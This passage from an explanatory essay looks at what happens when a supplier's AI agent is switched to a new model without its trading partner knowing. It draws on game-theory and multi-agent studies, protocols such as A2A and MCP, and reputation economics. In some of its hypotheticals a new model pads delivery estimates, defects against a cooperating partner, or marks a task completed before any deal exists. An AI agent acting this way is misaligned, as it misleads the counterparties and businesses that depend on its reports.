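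Real agents may not make this calculation. In prisoner's dilemma experiments reported in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), people cooperated 27.4% of the time when the chance of another round was 50%, and 37.6% of the time when it was 75%. The language models' rate hardly changed, going from 38.4% to 37.8%. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared fixed partners with shuffled ones and found that none of the open models tested consistently reproduced the way people respond to changing partners. An agent might therefore keep cooperating long after cooperation stopped benefiting it, or give up too soon. The limits are more useful to a deployer for deciding how to instruct an agent than for predicting what it will do without instructions.

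### One swap, round by round

Suppose the model behind the supplier's agent is replaced and the buying agent doesn't know. Affonso measured how often models cooperate after an opponent cooperates or defects, and we can use those rates for a rough calculation. The buying agent has Claude Opus 4.6's rates, cooperating 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection. The supplier's agent starts with GPT-4.1's rates, 72.2% and 1.5%, and changes to GPT-5 Mini's, 10.5% and 2.8%. This is a fairly extreme example, since the newer model is also from a smaller class.

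Both agents cooperated in the last round before the swap. In the first round after it, the buying agent still cooperates 92.8% of the time, because it is responding to the old version's move, but the new version cooperates only 10.5% of the time. In the second round, the buying agent responds to the new version's move, so its chance of cooperating is 0.105 × 92.8% + 0.895 × 4.5%, or about 14%. The table shows the results for later rounds alongside those for a relationship with no swap.

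| Round | Buying agent, no swap | Supplier's agent, no swap | Buying agent, swap | Supplier's agent, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.8% | 72.2% | 92.8% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 67.1% | 13.8% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 63.8% | 49.8% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Eventually | 15.5% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 3.4% |

The buying agent's expected score in round one falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. By round two, the agent has largely stopped cooperating, which is a sensible response to this partner.

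Cooperation also fades in the no-swap columns, though, even though these two agents had supposedly cooperated for months, which is a reason for caution about the method. The calculation treats pooled averages as fixed rules. Affonso pooled moves from ten different games and all kinds of opponents, including scripts that always defect, and included final rounds, when GPT-4.1 almost never cooperated. With a steady partner and no known end, GPT-4.1 would probably lapse less often than 28% of the time. The early gap between the two scenarios is more informative than the level of cooperation in either.

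An agent's response can also depend on its own last move. Chen, Ilami and colleagues (2024), in *Instigating Cooperation among LLM Agents using Adaptive Information Modulation*, tested Llama 3 70B, now an old model, 100 times after each combination of moves. It cooperated every time after mutual cooperation, never after only one side had defected, and 49% of the time after both had. A rule based only on the opponent's last move can't produce that pattern. If two copies kept to those rates, one agent's defection would lead to mutual defection in the next round, but both would be cooperating again after about seven rounds on average.

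### What happens at a handover

The calculation also assumes that the new model behaves in its usual way from the first round. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that models partly adopt the habits of the model whose history they inherit. The researchers swapped models partway through series of linked shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B worked from its own shopping history, it mentioned the budget and verified its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did both at nearly the smaller model's rate. Summarising the history before the handover weakened the effect considerably.

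A new model reading seven months of honest quotes might therefore be more honest than its usual rate suggests, at least at first, and more so if the supplier stores full transcripts instead of summaries. That could make the drop in the table smaller or delay it. But the tasks in this experiment had no counterparty, and copying a search habit is different from passing up 5 points.

The carry-over may also be short. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a substitute model's drift towards its predecessor's style mostly faded within one or two turns, although a trace remained up to turn 12. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of nine models, with one model taking over for the final turn of a conversation. The effect depended on the pair and its order, and reversing the order could turn a harmful effect into a neutral or even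 helpful one. Swaps among GPT-5 variants made almost no difference on a reading-comprehension test. On that test, an incoming model sometimes stuck to its predecessor's answers instead of rereading the passage. A supplier's new model might similarly honour an old promise because it sticks to what its predecessor said.

*The Handoff Tax* (2026) changed the model mid-conversation without announcing it and kept the user's messages identical. Those messages came from a script that reveals one requirement per turn, whatever the model does, so the user's side can't withdraw cooperation.

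*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) comes closest to testing the replacement of a counterpart, though it changes a scripted strategy rather than a model. Language models and humans played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a script that switched strategies midway. When the script switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered. According to the results table, the best model adapted in 3.7 rounds on average, compared with 5.4 for the ten human participants.

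The paper contradicts itself. Its introduction says that models took 24.5 rounds longer than people to adapt, but its abstract says that they rivalled or surpassed people. The text also says that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table shows cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the model. It is reasonable to conclude that a model can react to an abrupt change within a game, but how quickly is much less certain. A sudden switch between simple scripts is also probably easier to notice than a new model that pads its delivery estimates.

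Even an agent that notices the change may not adapt to it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in Overcooked, a game where two players prepare meals together. When a teammate switched tasks, agents often continued with a plan that no longer made sense, sometimes even after correctly working out what the teammate was now doing. The buying agent could likewise record that its supplier has become unreliable and still send next month's forecast as before.

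### When a harmless change looks like defection

The cases so far have involved a new version that is less cooperative, where withdrawing cooperation is the right response, if a slow one. But a new version can be just as cooperative as the old one and communicate differently. For example, if the supplier's new model drops the expiry line from its quotes, the buying agent might conclude that the supplier is avoiding a commitment and inflate its next forecast in return.

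If both agents play tit for tat, a single misreading can echo indefinitely:

1. Both agents cooperate, but the buying agent reads the supplier's move as a defection.
2. The buying agent retaliates. The supplier's agent has just seen cooperation, so it cooperates.
3. The supplier's agent retaliates for round two. The buying agent has just seen cooperation, so it cooperates.
4. The agents continue to take turns defecting.

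Each agent alternates between 5 points and none, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3, and each can point to a real defection by the other. If random misreadings continue in both directions, even rarely, the agents end up cooperating half the time and average 2.25 points. Under the harsher strategy from the replacement calculation, one misreading ends cooperation permanently. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes the same feedback loop among agents that learn as they play, in which each adapts to moves its partner never intended and the partner then adapts to that change.

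Llama 3 70B showed signs of this when Chen and colleagues told it that it and the agents around it had usually cooperated in the past. It cooperated 98% of the time after defecting against a cooperator, but only 3% of the time after another agent defected against it. Two such agents would take turns defecting nearly every round, much as in the list above, despite their records of cooperation.

The standard remedy is generous tit for tat, which forgives each apparent defection with probability *g* and otherwise retaliates. If both agents use it, the echo has probability *g* of ending at each round, so one misreading causes (1 − *g*)/*g* retaliations on average. When an agent forgives a real defector, it gets nothing in those rounds while the defector gets 5.

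| Chance of forgiving | Retaliations after one misreading | Forgiver's points per round against a constant defector | Defector's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (tit for tat) | No end | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4.5% | 21 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 33% | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

At 50% forgiveness, a constant defector earns as much as an honest partner. The practical limit is lower because a partner can also alternate between defecting and cooperating. It then gets 5 points when it defects and an average of 3*g* when it cooperates, which beats steady cooperation once *g* exceeds one third. Up to that point, more forgiveness shortens the echo without making it profitable for a patient partner to cheat. The forgiving agent still loses up to a third of a point per round against a version that defects anyway.

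Claude Opus 4.6's forgiveness rate of 4.5% is at the low end. If two agents forgave that rarely, a misread quote would set off about 21 retaliations, or nearly two years of monthly orders. But models can become more forgiving in noisy conditions. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament in which one player always moved at random. After cooperating and being defected on, OpenAI's model cooperated again 23.4% of the time, up from 15.5% with less noise, and Google's Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, up from 3.4%. Those agents met random behaviour throughout the tournament, whereas a buying agent that has had seven months without incident has no such reason to expect mistakes.

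Forgiveness works on occasional errors, but an update can change every message. If the buying agent misreads every quote from the updated supplier's agent as a defection and forgives 10% of the time, it will cooperate in only 10% of rounds. A supplier's agent playing tit for tat will copy those moves and defect in the other 90%. The buying agent will then be right that its partner is defecting, but its own retaliation will have caused those defections.

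The lasting fix is to restore the old signal or explain the new one, which can take a lot of work even for someone who controls all the agents. *TeamTR* (2026) replaced a Qwen2.5 agent with a Qwen3 agent in a team that shares one running conversation. It set an explicit system prompt for every agent, because the defaults could differ between the two generations, and turned off Qwen3's marked reasoning to keep it compatible. It also trained the new agent to respond to 500 situations from the old team's work as its predecessor had. The supplier could do something similar before an update. The restaurant chain controls only its own agent, so it could at most ask whether a quote without an expiry line is firm.

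### When the partner is still punishing the old version

An update can also make an agent more cooperative, and its partner may not notice. Suppose the supplier's agent runs on GPT-5 Mini, and the two agents have settled into padding delivery times and inflating forecasts. The supplier then switches to GPT-4.1. Under Affonso's rates, the buying agent cooperates 4.5% of the time in the next round, since it is still responding to the old version. The new version inherits the same record and cooperates only 1.5% of the time, less than GPT-5 Mini's 2.8%. It returns cooperation far more often than GPT-5 Mini does, but at first the buying agent rarely cooperates.

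In the opening rounds of Affonso's games, when there was no record of past moves, GPT-4.1 cooperated 89.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 always did. After an update, the same two models could begin by cooperating or remain stuck in mutual defection, depending on whether they treated the update as a fresh start.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examines how an agent gets stuck in this way. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, played 250 games of 30 rounds against scripted opponents. The researchers measured which type of opponent the model inferred at each step of its reasoning. Against tit for tat, its final inference was wrong in nearly half of the rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly misidentified tit for tat as a player that always defects, and so kept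 defecting against an opponent that would have returned cooperation.

Some of these mistakes were unavoidable. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections, tit for tat looks identical to constant defection. But in 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, the model had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning and then switched to the wrong answer. It also expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not it was right. A supplier would find it hard to regain the cooperation of a buying agent with this tendency, because the agent would be unlikely to recheck its judgment of the supplier.

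A longer memory can make agents cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. Replacing the history with invented cooperative records of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so the content of the record mattered as well as its length.

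Perhaps the buying agent could give less weight to rounds from before an update, if it knew when the update happened. Discarding old records would lose the good ones too, and a supplier could abuse the practice by announcing an update whenever it wanted its past behaviour forgotten.

The buying agent can test whether its partner has changed even without knowing the date of the update. It can cooperate for two rounds in the middle of mutual defection and see whether its partner cooperates in return. If the new version plays tit for tat, the buying agent loses 1 point in the first round and gains 2 in every later one. If the new version always defects, the buying agent loses 1 point in each of the two rounds and then returns to defecting. The offer is worth making if the chance that the new version reciprocates is at least 10% when *d* is 0.9, or at least 44% when *d* is 0.6.

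Either side can make a conciliatory offer, and there is some evidence that agents accept them. In a game described in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the researchers staged a betrayal in round six by raising the opponent's move to 5.625, and the agent retaliated with 5.0. In round seven, they cut the opponent's move to 2.5, and the agent dropped to 3.75. The opponent had therefore conceded more than the agent did. A supplier's new agent might similarly have to offer better than normal terms to restore the trading relationship.

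A replacement model could apologise for its predecessor's moves. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the result of a prisoner's dilemma round that they hadn't played. Both agents could apologise and, in one experiment, take on some of the other's penalty as compensation. They then saw each other's decisions and chose whether to cooperate in the next round. A model that takes over an existing agent is in much the same position, since it has to answer for moves it never made.

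The apologies didn't reliably predict what the agents did next. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after being exploited and then continued to defect, even when its opponent cooperated. Compensation helped with some models. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected alone and offered compensation with its apology, both sides cooperated in the next round, but this didn't happen with Claude or Mistral. The agents in each pair ran on the same model and made only one move after the apology. The chain's agent may run on a different model from its supplier's, and it would need to know whether the better behaviour lasts beyond the next order.

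## What do agents rely on that no protocol specifies?

A buying agent that treats a quote without an expiry line as a draft is relying on something its supplier never promised. Software engineers know this problem as Hyrum's law. As Willison (2018) quotes it, once an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever you promise in the contract. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, made the observation after seeing the simplest changes to shared code cause failures in distant systems.

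The law follows partly from arithmetic. Suppose each customer has an independent 1% chance of relying on a particular quirk. With ten customers, the chance that at least one relies on it is about 10%. With 500, it is above 99%, so a provider whose model runs in thousands of agents should expect almost any change to cause trouble for somebody. A single customer, such as the restaurant chain, is also at risk because one update can change many quirks at once. If a new version drops 20 quirks and the chain has an independent 1% chance of relying on each, the risk of trouble is about 18%.

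Agents make the problem worse in two ways. When a programmer relies on a quirk of someone else's software, that reliance is in the code, where a colleague can find it. But a buying agent can come to rely on its supplier's habits just because they fill the transcripts in its memory, and then neither company has a list of what to retest after an update. Failures are also harder to notice. A program that receives a date in the wrong format often stops with an error, but a language model will usually interpret an unfamiliar message somehow and carry on.

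The table gives some habits that the chain's buying agent might have come to rely on.

| | Old habit of the supplier's agent | What the buying agent learned to do | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | Puts the price on the last line | Takes the last number as the price | The last number is the shipping cost |
| Acceptance | Writes "agreed in principle" for a firm yes | Cancels its backup order on reading the phrase | The phrase means only that talks can continue |
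| Clarification | Asks about anything ambiguous | Writes short orders and waits for questions | The new version guesses |
| Refusal | Turns down most orders that the factory can't fill | Treats an accepted order as safe | The new version accepts everything |
| Opening offer | Starts 20% above its lowest price | Asks for a sixth off | The new version starts 40% above |

The last row can cost the chain money even if both agents understand every word. For example, the supplier's lowest price might be €100. The old version opened at €120, and the buying agent's usual sixth off brought the price down to exactly €100. The new version opens at €140, so with the same sixth off the buying agent pays nearly €117, though it appears to have negotiated as well as ever.

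A buying agent can rely more on an acceptance when the factory's agent refuses orders the factory can't fill. Suppose the factory can't fill 10% of the orders it receives, and the old version of its agent refused 90% of those. About 1% of the orders it accepted would then fail. If the new version accepts everything, 10% will fail, but the buying agent's records will still say "accepted" for each order.

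### When "agreed in principle" stops meaning yes

Suppose the two agents also arrange a small top-up order every week. Under the old version, the supplier's agent checks the stock, reserves the goods and then writes "agreed in principle". A formal confirmation follows the next day. This has happened 30 weeks in a row, so the buying agent now cancels its standby order with a second supplier as soon as it sees the phrase.

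The new version writes "agreed in principle" once it finds the price acceptable, before checking or reserving anything. This is closer to what the phrase normally means in business. On Monday it sends the phrase, and the buying agent cancels the standby order. On Tuesday another customer buys the stock. On Wednesday the supplier's agent reports, truthfully, that it can't supply the goods and never confirmed that it would.

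Suppose it costs €200 to keep the standby order and an extra €2,500 to buy the goods elsewhere in an emergency. Cancelling makes sense if the chance of a failed deal is below 8%. A simple way to estimate that chance is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 30 successes, the estimate is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so the buying agent is right to cancel.

If 30% of deals now fail, cancelling saves €200 a week but costs €750 on average. Yet after one failure in the first week, the buying agent's estimate of the failure rate rises only to 2 in 33, or 6%, so it keeps cancelling. Under its rule, it will pay for at least two emergency purchases before it stops, and at least three if the second failure comes after the fifth week.

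If the buying agent knew the date of the update, it could start a new record and keep the standby order from the first week. But if the update turned out to be harmless, the agent would spend €2,200 on standby orders over the 11 successful orders it would need to bring its estimate below 8% again.

Asking a question such as "Is that a firm acceptance?" would have prevented the problem, but the buying agent had no reason to ask after 30 weeks in which the answer would always have been yes. It now has a record of what look like broken promises, and an agent that plays tit for tat would retaliate.

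### How agents settle on a convention

No one in this example proposed that "agreed in principle" should mean yes. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how such conventions form among language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They used a naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word.

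In the main experiment, 24 agents run on the same model. At each step, the program picks two of them at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent can see its last five interactions, including both players' choices and its score. The prompt doesn't mention a group, so as far as an agent knows, it is playing with one partner for 100 rounds. The program shuffles the list of letters each time so that agents can't coordinate by choosing the first one.

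Groups running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2 70B groups took longer. Llama 3 groups also reached agreement when they had 200 agents or could choose from all 26 letters.

Ashery and colleagues examined the process more closely with only two letters, Q and M. After a match in its first interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched 97.3% of the time. In a large group, this spreads whichever letter gets ahead. It works badly at first when the same two agents keep meeting, because both switch at once and mismatch again. At the measured rates, two Llama 3.1 agents that began with different letters would match only about 5% of the time on their second attempt. If they missed again, they would match about 53% of the time on the third.

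Something similar could happen after an update if both sides adjust to each other. The supplier's new model might read the old transcripts and go back to using "agreed in principle" to mean a firm yes, just as the buying agent learns to treat it as a maybe.

Groups of Llama 3 agents tended to settle on particular letters. Agents with no history had no measurable preference between Q and M, but all 40 of their groups settled on M. With X and Y, all 40 settled on X. The evidence is weaker for F and J, where F won 24 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

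Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M to how agents respond to their history. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played M and then Q, and its partner had done the opposite both times, it chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The researchers found a similar bias in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training, so they couldn't attribute the bias to that training.

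A supplier that tests a new version on its own, with an empty memory, would miss this kind of preference. The favoured letters also differed between models, so an old and a new version could lead the same two companies to different conventions, even if neither version starts with a preference.

### How firmly a convention holds

In a further experiment, Ashery and colleagues gave every agent a memory in which one letter had always worked. They then added a committed minority, agents that always use the other letter, to see what share was needed to convert everyone else. Theoretical models put this share between 10% and 40%, and laboratory experiments with people support a figure of about 25%. For language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%.

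The extremes of this range come from different set-ups. The 2% figure is for Llama 3 in groups of 48 whose agents remembered only three interactions, and it means a single agent was enough. The 67% figure, or 16 agents, is for Llama 2 in groups of 24 whose agents remembered five. Groups also took more agents to convert when they were using the letter they would probably have chosen anyway than when they were using the other letter.

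The result closest to a model update involved no committed agents. When every agent's memory contained only successful uses of Q, groups running on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept using Q, but Llama 3.1 groups immediately switched to M.

The choice rates from the two-letter game suggest how this could happen. After two successful uses of Q, a Llama 3.1 agent still tried M 1.1% of the time, but after two successful uses of M, it tried Q only 0.1% of the time. Slips to M were also more likely to spread. An agent that had succeeded with Q and then met a partner playing M switched to M 93.6% of the time, compared with 84.1% in the reverse case.

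The researchers didn't replace any models in this experiment, and they wrote the memories themselves. But a model that takes over an existing agent also starts with a record it didn't produce, and a perfect record of success wasn't enough to make Llama 3.1 keep the convention. If a whole group using Q had switched from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it would probably have abandoned Q, although no one had asked for a change and Q had never failed. Every group ran on a single model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if only some of the agents switched.

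Conventions are also easy to repair in a naming game, because both players see a mismatch immediately and lose the same number of points. In the top-up example, the buying agent discovered the mismatch two days later, after it had cancelled its standby order, and only the chain lost money.

### What a protocol can settle

One remedy is to make the agents state their meaning unambiguously. Researchers tried this long before language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares today's agents with earlier ones that used formal languages such as FIPA-ACL. Every FIPA-ACL message had a label, called a performative, that gave the sender's intention, such as making a request.

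The idea comes from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that distinguishes the content of a sentence from what a speaker does by saying it. "The window is open" may be information, a request to close it or a warning about the cold. FIPA-ACL required the sender to declare which one it meant, but a language model writes only the sentence, so the recipient has to infer the intention.

The older agents also coordinated explicitly, through agreed procedures for jobs such as handing part of a task to another agent. Agents built on language models often coordinate implicitly. In an example from Bădică and colleagues, one agent announces that it will summarise the meeting notes, and another infers that it shouldn't do the same, though no rule requires it to hold back. If an update makes the second agent less likely to draw that inference, the team may get two summaries. It may get none if the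 first agent, after an update, announces the work but doesn't do it.

Formal messages were short, quick to process and could be checked in advance. But all the agents had to share a vocabulary that someone had defined beforehand, and they handled anything new badly. Bădică and colleagues describe the FIPA standards as a failed attempt at standardisation. Natural language avoids much of this design work and can express far more, but it is ambiguous, requires more computation and makes behaviour less predictable.

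Current protocols specify less than FIPA-ACL did. Agent2Agent (A2A), for example, lets agents communicate even though different companies may have built them. Its messages can contain text, files or structured data, and each task has a status, such as working, completed, rejected or waiting for input. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and the card can include a version number.

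A2A doesn't define what the text in a message commits the sender to, so a message containing "agreed in principle" is valid whether the old or the new version of the model sends it. The model or its control code also determines when a task status applies. The old version might have marked a task as completed only once both sides had a deal, while the new one might do so as soon as it has written a quote.

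The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools. According to Bădică and colleagues, an MCP server lists its tools, receives the agent's request, runs the tool and returns the result. The model decides when to use a tool and which one, based on descriptions in ordinary language.

That decision changed in the top-up example. The old version called the reservation tool before writing "agreed in principle", and the new one doesn't. Every call that either version makes can be valid under MCP. The protocol's 2026 deprecation policy wouldn't help, since it covers retiring features of the protocol, and the reservation tool still works.

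Agents could also combine the two styles, for example by exploring a deal in ordinary language and closing it with a formal message. Bădică and colleagues mention Agora, a proposed protocol that lets agents switch between ways of communicating according to the situation. In August 2025, they considered such proposals very immature and warned that these might not win wide acceptance.

### Hidden parts of the interface

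Agents can share a message format and still depend on settings that no one thinks of as part of it. *TeamTR* measured how much this can matter by replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent in a three-agent team. Without any preparation, the swap immediately cut the team's accuracy on competition mathematics by 18.3 percentage points.

The researchers then repeated the swap with more and more preparation. Each row of the table adds one step to those above it.

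| Preparation | Immediate drop in accuracy (points) | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Set the system prompt explicitly for every agent | 12.1 | 67.5% |
| Turn off marked reasoning | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| Convert tool calls to one format | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Train the new agent on 500 situations from the old team's work | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The system prompt made the largest difference. A deployer who never wrote one may have been relying on Qwen2.5's default, and could lose it in the upgrade without knowing it existed.

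If a supplier's control code failed to remove marked reasoning from a message to another company's buying agent, that agent might learn the supplier's lowest price. This could be expensive for the supplier.

The first three steps involved only instructions and format, and together removed about two thirds of the drop. The last step was a kind of compatibility training, which continued until the new agent's word probabilities in the 500 situations were close to its predecessor's. It removed another 3.3 points. The researchers didn't test the steps separately, so the measured effect of each depends partly on the order in which they were applied.

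These results come from agents that had trained together and shared a goal. None of them could gain by bargaining harder, so the experiment can't measure how much of the damage in a commercial relationship would come from hidden settings. But a deployer can inspect such settings before an update, and writing down a default system prompt takes less work than retraining a model. The supplier could make most of these changes without the chain's help if it kept a record of its old agent's setup.

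### An interface that stays the same

Another approach keeps the interface fixed and adapts each new model to it. *LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents that exchange internal representations, which are long lists of numbers, instead of text. One model sends these to another through a trained converter. This avoids the delay of writing and rereading messages, but a converter works only for the models it was trained on.

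Zhu and colleagues first replaced the sending model without changing the converter. A receiving Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 12.0% to 0.67%, hardly better than the 0.5% it scored with no message. Its accuracy at predicting the next action in a simulated household fell from 23.6% to zero.

LatBridge places a third model, the Bridge, between the two agents. One converter translates from the sender to the Bridge and another from the Bridge to the receiver. When the sender's model changes, only the sender's converter needs replacing. The Bridge also requires fewer converters when there are many models. Ten models that all send to and receive from one another would need 90 direct converters but only 20 with a Bridge.

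Zhu and colleagues tested eight combinations of small sending, Bridge and receiving models. Average accuracy was 14.8% on the mathematics problems and 27.3% on the household test, roughly the same as for the original direct pairs, so communication still worked after a change of model. This required a suitable converter for the new model, which someone may have to train first.

A faster mode of LatBridge had higher average scores, but these are poor evidence that communication survives a change of sender. In this mode, the system builds the receiver's input from the task prompt and doesn't use the sender's representations. For a given Bridge and receiver, the scores were therefore identical whichever model was sending.

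The Bridge also has to stay the same. If it changed, the converters on both sides might need retraining, and every agent connected to it could be affected. A shared standard has the same weakness. Companies that use one don't have to adapt to each partner's updates, but they all depend on its maintainer to announce changes.

Agents that exchange text face a problem that is harder to notice than the one these converters face. When the sender changed in the LatBridge pilot, communication failed so completely that anyone would have noticed. If the supplier's agent switches to a new model, it will still write clear, polite messages, but the buying agent may misread them for weeks.

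### What the two companies could write down

The chain and its supplier could apply the same idea to their own messages by agreeing that ordinary text is only for discussion and that a deal exists only when the supplier's agent sends a structured message. That message would state the price, quantity, delivery date and expiry time, and that the offer is binding. A2A can already carry structured data, so they would need to agree only on the fields and their meaning.

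Ordinary software could then reject a message with a missing field and compare the promised delivery date with the actual one. "Agreed in principle" would not commit anyone under either version, and the buying agent would keep its standby order until the binding message arrived. If the supplier failed to deliver after that, both sides could see that it had broken a promise. This would prevent some of the misreadings that lead reciprocal agents to retaliate against an honest partner.

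But a fixed form can't anticipate everything. Suppose the chain wants to repeat last month's order but hold back the lids until one of its restaurants reopens. A language model can handle this in a sentence. With a form, the agents must either turn the request down or put it in a notes field, where they will soon develop new conventions. They may also develop conventions around the form itself. If the old version always sent the binding message within an hour, the buying agent might start to treat a longer wait as a refusal.

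A protocol also has little effect on how hard a model bargains or how readily it cooperates. Affonso's games had explicit rules and no phrases to misinterpret, yet GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less often than GPT-4o Mini.

A record of commitments would help catch a new version that breaks its promises, but not one that makes less generous promises and keeps them. If the supplier's agent used to quote six days and now quotes eleven, it can enter the new figure in the correct field, mark it as binding and deliver on the eleventh day. The order will pass every check, and the other agents in the chain still won't be able to tell whether the factory was busy or the new model pads its estimates.

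## Does an agent's track record survive an update?

When a quote is hard to interpret, the buying agent can look at how past deals with the same supplier turned out. But the old model earned the supplier's seven months of good ratings, and the new one may not perform as well. Economists studied a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Businesses often change hands but keep their names, and customers may not find out.

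### Reputation when the owner can change

*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market with two kinds of firm. Competent firms can choose high or low effort, while inept firms can only make a low effort. Customers see the results but not the effort, and even a firm that tries hard sometimes has a bad result. Occasionally a firm leaves and another takes over its reputation without customers noticing. The price depends on how likely customers think the firm is to be competent and trying hard.

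Mailath and Samuelson, who also wrote the related paper *Your Reputation is Who You're Not, Not Who You'd Like to Be*, found that some risk of hidden replacement can keep a firm working hard. Without that risk, a firm with a long record eventually has customers so convinced of its competence that one bad result barely changes their minds, so it has little reason to keep making an effort. If an inept firm might have taken over unseen, customers keep watching for bad results, and a competent firm has to keep showing that it has not been replaced.

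For example, suppose high effort produces a good result 90% of the time and low effort 60%. Customers initially think a firm is equally likely to be competent or inept, half of all replacements are competent, and competent firms always try hard. The table shows the probability customers assign to the firm being competent after 20 good results in a row, and how far one bad result then lowers it.

| Chance of replacement per round | After 20 good results | After one bad result | Drop (points) |
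|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.97% | 99.88% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 92.9% | 75.2% | 17.7 |
| 50% | 59.3% | 38.4% | 21.0 |
| 90% | 51.1% | 47.1% | 4.0 |

A 5% risk makes a bad result hurt the firm far more. At 50%, the drop after a bad result is slightly larger, but half the time the firm will have left before it feels the effect. At 90%, 20 good results are almost no evidence about the current firm, so building a reputation is hardly worth the effort.

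The result holds only if high effort costs the firm little enough and customers respond only to their belief about the firm's type. If customers could all agree to boycott a firm for a while after a bad result, they could keep its effort high even with no risk of the firm being replaced.

Unlike a departing owner, the supplier stays in business when its model changes and continues to profit from the name, so it has more reason to test a new version properly. But if the chain is certain that nothing has changed, it will blame early failures on bad luck, and the supplier can get away with less testing.

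Mailath and Samuelson also found that a competent firm is most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept firms do better by buying either a low reputation or a high one that they can run down. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, likewise found that abler owners can't outbid less able ones for names with good reputations. The market still gives owners near retirement as much reason to work hard as young ones, because they can sell the name.

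A deployer can exploit the excellent ratings its agent already has by switching the agent to a cheaper model. It can then save money on every message and keep winning business until the ratings reflect the new model's performance.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) reached a more hopeful result in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*. They studied a long-lived player, such as a supplier, that deals with a series of short-lived players, such as customers, and may be replaced at any time without their knowledge. Some replacements always behave well, so customers can never rule out that they are dealing with one, even after a run of very bad behaviour. If the chance of replacement is 1% per round and one replacement in ten always behaves well, customers begin each round believing there is at least a 0.1% chance that the supplier is such a player.

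That is enough for a patient enough player to rebuild its reputation. Ekmekci and colleagues calculated a minimum payoff for the player that holds after any history. As the player becomes more patient and replacement becomes rarer, this minimum approaches what the player could earn by publicly committing in advance. If replacement becomes rare too quickly, customers will think a well-behaved successor too unlikely for the possibility to help. The conditions hold when the game is played very frequently, so the result fits agents that trade many times a day better than a chain that orders monthly from a supplier whose model changes every six weeks.

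### How much of the old record should count?

Suppose the supplier's agent has succeeded in 95 of 100 deals when the supplier announces a new model. The buying agent could estimate the other agent's reliability as it did in the top-up example, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This is equivalent to starting from a uniform prior, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely before any deals are observed. If all the old evidence still counts, the estimate is 96/102, or about 94%.

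If each old deal now counts for only a fraction *w* of a new one, the estimate is (95*w* + 1)/(100*w* + 2). The last column of the table shows the buying agent's estimate if five of the next ten deals failed.

| Weight of old evidence | Estimate after the update | Estimate after five failures in ten new deals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94.1% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 86.3% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 70.5% |
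| 1% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Halving the weight of an agent's old record barely changes the first estimate of its reliability after an update. The lower weight matters more once new results come in, because a buying agent that counts every old deal in full will still expect 90% reliability from an agent that has just failed half the time.

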